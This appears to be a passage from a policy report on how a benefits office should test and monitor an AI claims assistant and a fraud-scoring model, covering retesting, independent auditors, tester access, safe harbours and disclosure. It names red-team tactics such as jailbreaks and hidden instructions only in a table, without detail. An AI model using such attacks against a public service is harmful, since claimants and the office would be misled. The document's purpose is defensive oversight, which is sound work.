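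### Testing again after a change

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lose its force when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change has to be. For the benefits assistant, the office could sort changes like this:

- **New model or new power**, such as changing bank details: run every test again.
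- **New instructions, guardrail or search step:** run the question set and a short red-team exercise, hold 1,080 new conversations, and return to the second pilot stage.
- **New policy**, such as a savings limit of £6,000: rewrite the expected answers, work out again who could profit by moving money, and retest the staff.
- **Corrected spelling on the page:** run the nightly question set.

This is a compromise because, strictly, any change to the assistant's behaviour restarts the count, and 1,080 conversations support a limit of only 1 in 200. The office can make full tests affordable by releasing its changes together every few months.

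Suppliers may also change a model without telling their customers in time. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint". More simply, the office could send the model the same few hundred questions every night and investigate any sudden change in the answers. Its contract should require advance notice of changes and let the office keep the old version while it tests the new one.

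### The same regime for a scoring model

A model that scores claims for inspection needs the same regime, but most of the tests change.

| Part of the regime | Benefits assistant | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Rare serious errors | Wrong flags and missed cases, for each group |
| Early tests | Question sets and simulated users | Past cases that the developers haven't used, and a count of people who could profitably change their score |
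| Red team | Jailbreaks, hidden instructions and scripted claims | People who know the formula, and staff who can alter the data |
| Experiment | Claimants use the assistant or the website | Volunteers earn money for changing one input at a time |
| Test of staff | Wrongly filed claims | Wrong scores, including low scores for claims with serious errors |
| Pilot | Gradual freedom to file claims | Silent running, then random assignment to the model or to caseworkers |
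| Monitoring | A random sample of conversations | Random checks of unflagged claims, and counts on each side of the cutoff |

Even a useful scoring model flags many honest people, so the office has to measure how often it does so rather than expect a long run without errors. If the model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 honest applicants, the true rate is probably between about 8 and 12 per cent. Comparing this rate between groups takes more cases, and Amsterdam's pilot was too small to do it reliably.

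### Who tests, and who pays

The benefits office wants a successful launch and the supplier wants to be paid, so neither should choose the testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes outside evaluators as "crucial" to trusted adoption. But evaluators who depend on the supplier for work may not be independent.

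The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of them, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked a fifth of their readings without warning and, in the second year, linked their pay to accuracy.

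Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the standard. The changes made false reports 80 per cent less likely, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors.

Gujarat already had rules against dishonest audits, but they had not been enough. An auditor could lose its licence for inaccurate reports, and could work for the same plant for only three years in a row. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the state's regulator adopted random assignment and rechecking in 2015.

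The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI system, because a second inspector can repeat a reading at the same pipe. A government could still copy all four changes. Departments would pay into a central fund, whose managers would randomly assign a qualified team to each system and have another team repeat a fifth of the tests.

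Finding enough testers may be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in testing the most advanced AI employ only a few hundred people. A benefits assistant needs fewer of these specialists, because welfare advisers can mark most of its conversations. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a way of paying auditors because evidence on the alternatives is limited.

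### Access to a supplier's system

At a minimum, testers need to be able to send the assistant thousands of messages without hitting a usage limit, and they need its instructions, records of its past failures and a version without guardrails. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both how a team built a system and what it produces. A tester who sees only the assistant's answers can't tell whether its developers had already used the same questions to develop it.

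Suppliers have good reasons to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in a secure environment, where they can examine the system without taking anything away and the company can't watch the tests. They also suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. If the supplier of the benefits assistant blocks a test, the office could count that test as failed.

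The office has to put these rights in the contract, because it will have little bargaining power after signing. The US memorandum on buying AI directs agencies to include terms that let them regularly monitor and evaluate a system, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. In March 2026 the General Services Administration went further with a draft clause that would require its suppliers to report AI incidents within 72 hours and let the government run automated tests at any time, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The agency published a revised clause in June, which was still a proposal in July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

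A deadline like 72 hours suits a first warning but is too short for a full explanation. The supplier could report a leak within three days and its cause a month later. Other departments that use the same model should get the warning too.

### Protection for outside testers

Some faults will be found only if outsiders look for them, which can be legally risky in the United States. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that good-faith AI research has no clear legal safe harbour, meaning a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. This is a particular problem for public services because existing protections concentrate on security, and somebody who tests whether an assistant treats Welsh speakers fairly may not count as a security researcher.

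The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a voluntary agreement in which companies promise not to punish good-faith research, even if it embarrasses them, and researchers promise to protect privacy and avoid harming users. The security company HackerOne launched a framework of this kind in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026).

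The benefits office could offer similar protection to anyone who uses a practice copy of the service with invented claimants, reports faults privately and gives the office time to fix them. The supplier would have to agree as well, or it could still close the researcher's account. The protection shouldn't cover false claims on the live service, since anyone caught committing fraud could then claim to be a researcher.

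### The cost of testing and delay

Testing can harm people by delaying a useful service. Suppose the assistant would lead 200 more eligible households a month to claim their £1,200, and testing delays it by three months. If those 600 households never claim, they lose £720,000 between them. With the £280,000 spent on tests, the total cost is £1 million.

Suppose the untested assistant has a hidden fault that causes serious errors in 1 conversation in 50, which is 3,800 more errors a year than the limit allows. If each of these costs someone £500, the harm comes to £1.9 million a year. If the office would take a year to notice the fault without testing, then testing is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above about 53 per cent. If it would take two years, the threshold falls to 26 per cent. New York's chatbot stayed online for more than two years, so a delay that long is plausible.

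The objection therefore has some force, and for a low-risk tool it may be decisive. For the benefits assistant, the office can reduce the harm from delay by releasing each part once it passes. The assistant could help people find the right form, for example, while tests of its filing continue. The office can also drop tests that could not affect its decision. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises advice from its French counterpart that evaluators with limited resources should first work out which results matter to a decision.

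Departments could also share question sets, household cards and contract terms. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that federal agencies were missing chances to share what they had learned about buying AI, including testing requirements. Small suppliers would benefit most, because a fixed cost of £280,000 might keep them out of the market.

### Learning only from live use

New York's mayor defended the MyCity chatbot by saying that it was normal for users to find the problems in new technology. Pilots and monitoring also let a team learn from users, but claimants may report only a few of the errors they encounter. If the assistant makes a serious error in 1 in 50 conversations, 5,400 conversations will contain about 108 serious errors. Advisers who mark every test conversation should find most of them. If real claimants report 1 in 20, the office will learn of about five, and more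 than 100 people will have problems that the office doesn't know to fix.

Live use is also a poor way to learn about deliberate attacks, because a successful fraudster has every reason to keep quiet.

### Whether published results help attackers

A detailed report could show criminals how to break the assistant. But without any report, claimants can't judge the service, and officials can withhold awkward results, as they reportedly did after the CAMLIS exercise.

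Most of what the public needs to know is of little use to an attacker. The office can publish its limits, the number and type of tests, the results for each group, the names of the testers, who paid them and the reasons for the release decision. It should withhold the wording of attacks that still work, the current question set and the timing of planted errors. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute also recommends disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding details such as jailbreaks. Keeping some questions private also prevents developers from training a model on them.

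Somebody independent should check what the office has removed. Brundage and colleagues describe how METR, an AI testing organisation, read the full version of a document from the AI company Anthropic and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. An audit office could do the same for a benefits assistant. The office running the assistant can publish the details of an attack once it has fixed the weakness and other users of the model have had time to do so.

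### Testing on people who need the service

People who depend on benefits are in a weak position to refuse a test. The test still needs to include them, because otherwise the office would discover the assistant's effect on them only after release, when nobody is watching as closely. Most of the regime avoids the problem by using invented households. Participants can stop whenever they like and still be paid for taking part, and nothing they do affects a real claim.

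The pilot is harder to justify because real money is at stake. Claimants need to know that they are dealing with an AI, that it may make mistakes and that they can choose a person instead. But if the assistant takes three days and a caseworker takes six weeks, somebody who is behind on the rent can't freely refuse the assistant. The office should therefore process both kinds of claim at the same speed during the pilot, even if this means delaying some of the claims the assistant handles.

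The office should also bear the cost of the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant wrongly turns someone away, the office can backdate their award. If it causes an overpayment to a claimant who answered honestly, the office can write off the debt.

Agencies should keep a human alternative available after release. US policy has moved away from this. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) notes that agencies must still offer human review and appeals for decisions that rely on high-impact AI, but that the new memorandum drops the previous one's opt-out provision. An appeal may come too late for a family that needed the money last month, and it doesn't help people who give up before getting a decision. Keeping caseworkers available also gives the office a comparison group, and a service to fall back on if it has to stop using the assistant.

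Consent doesn't work for a fraud-scoring model, because dishonest applicants would opt out. The office can first run the model without acting on its scores. Once the scores influence inspections, applicants should know that the office uses a model and be able to ask a person to reconsider the result.
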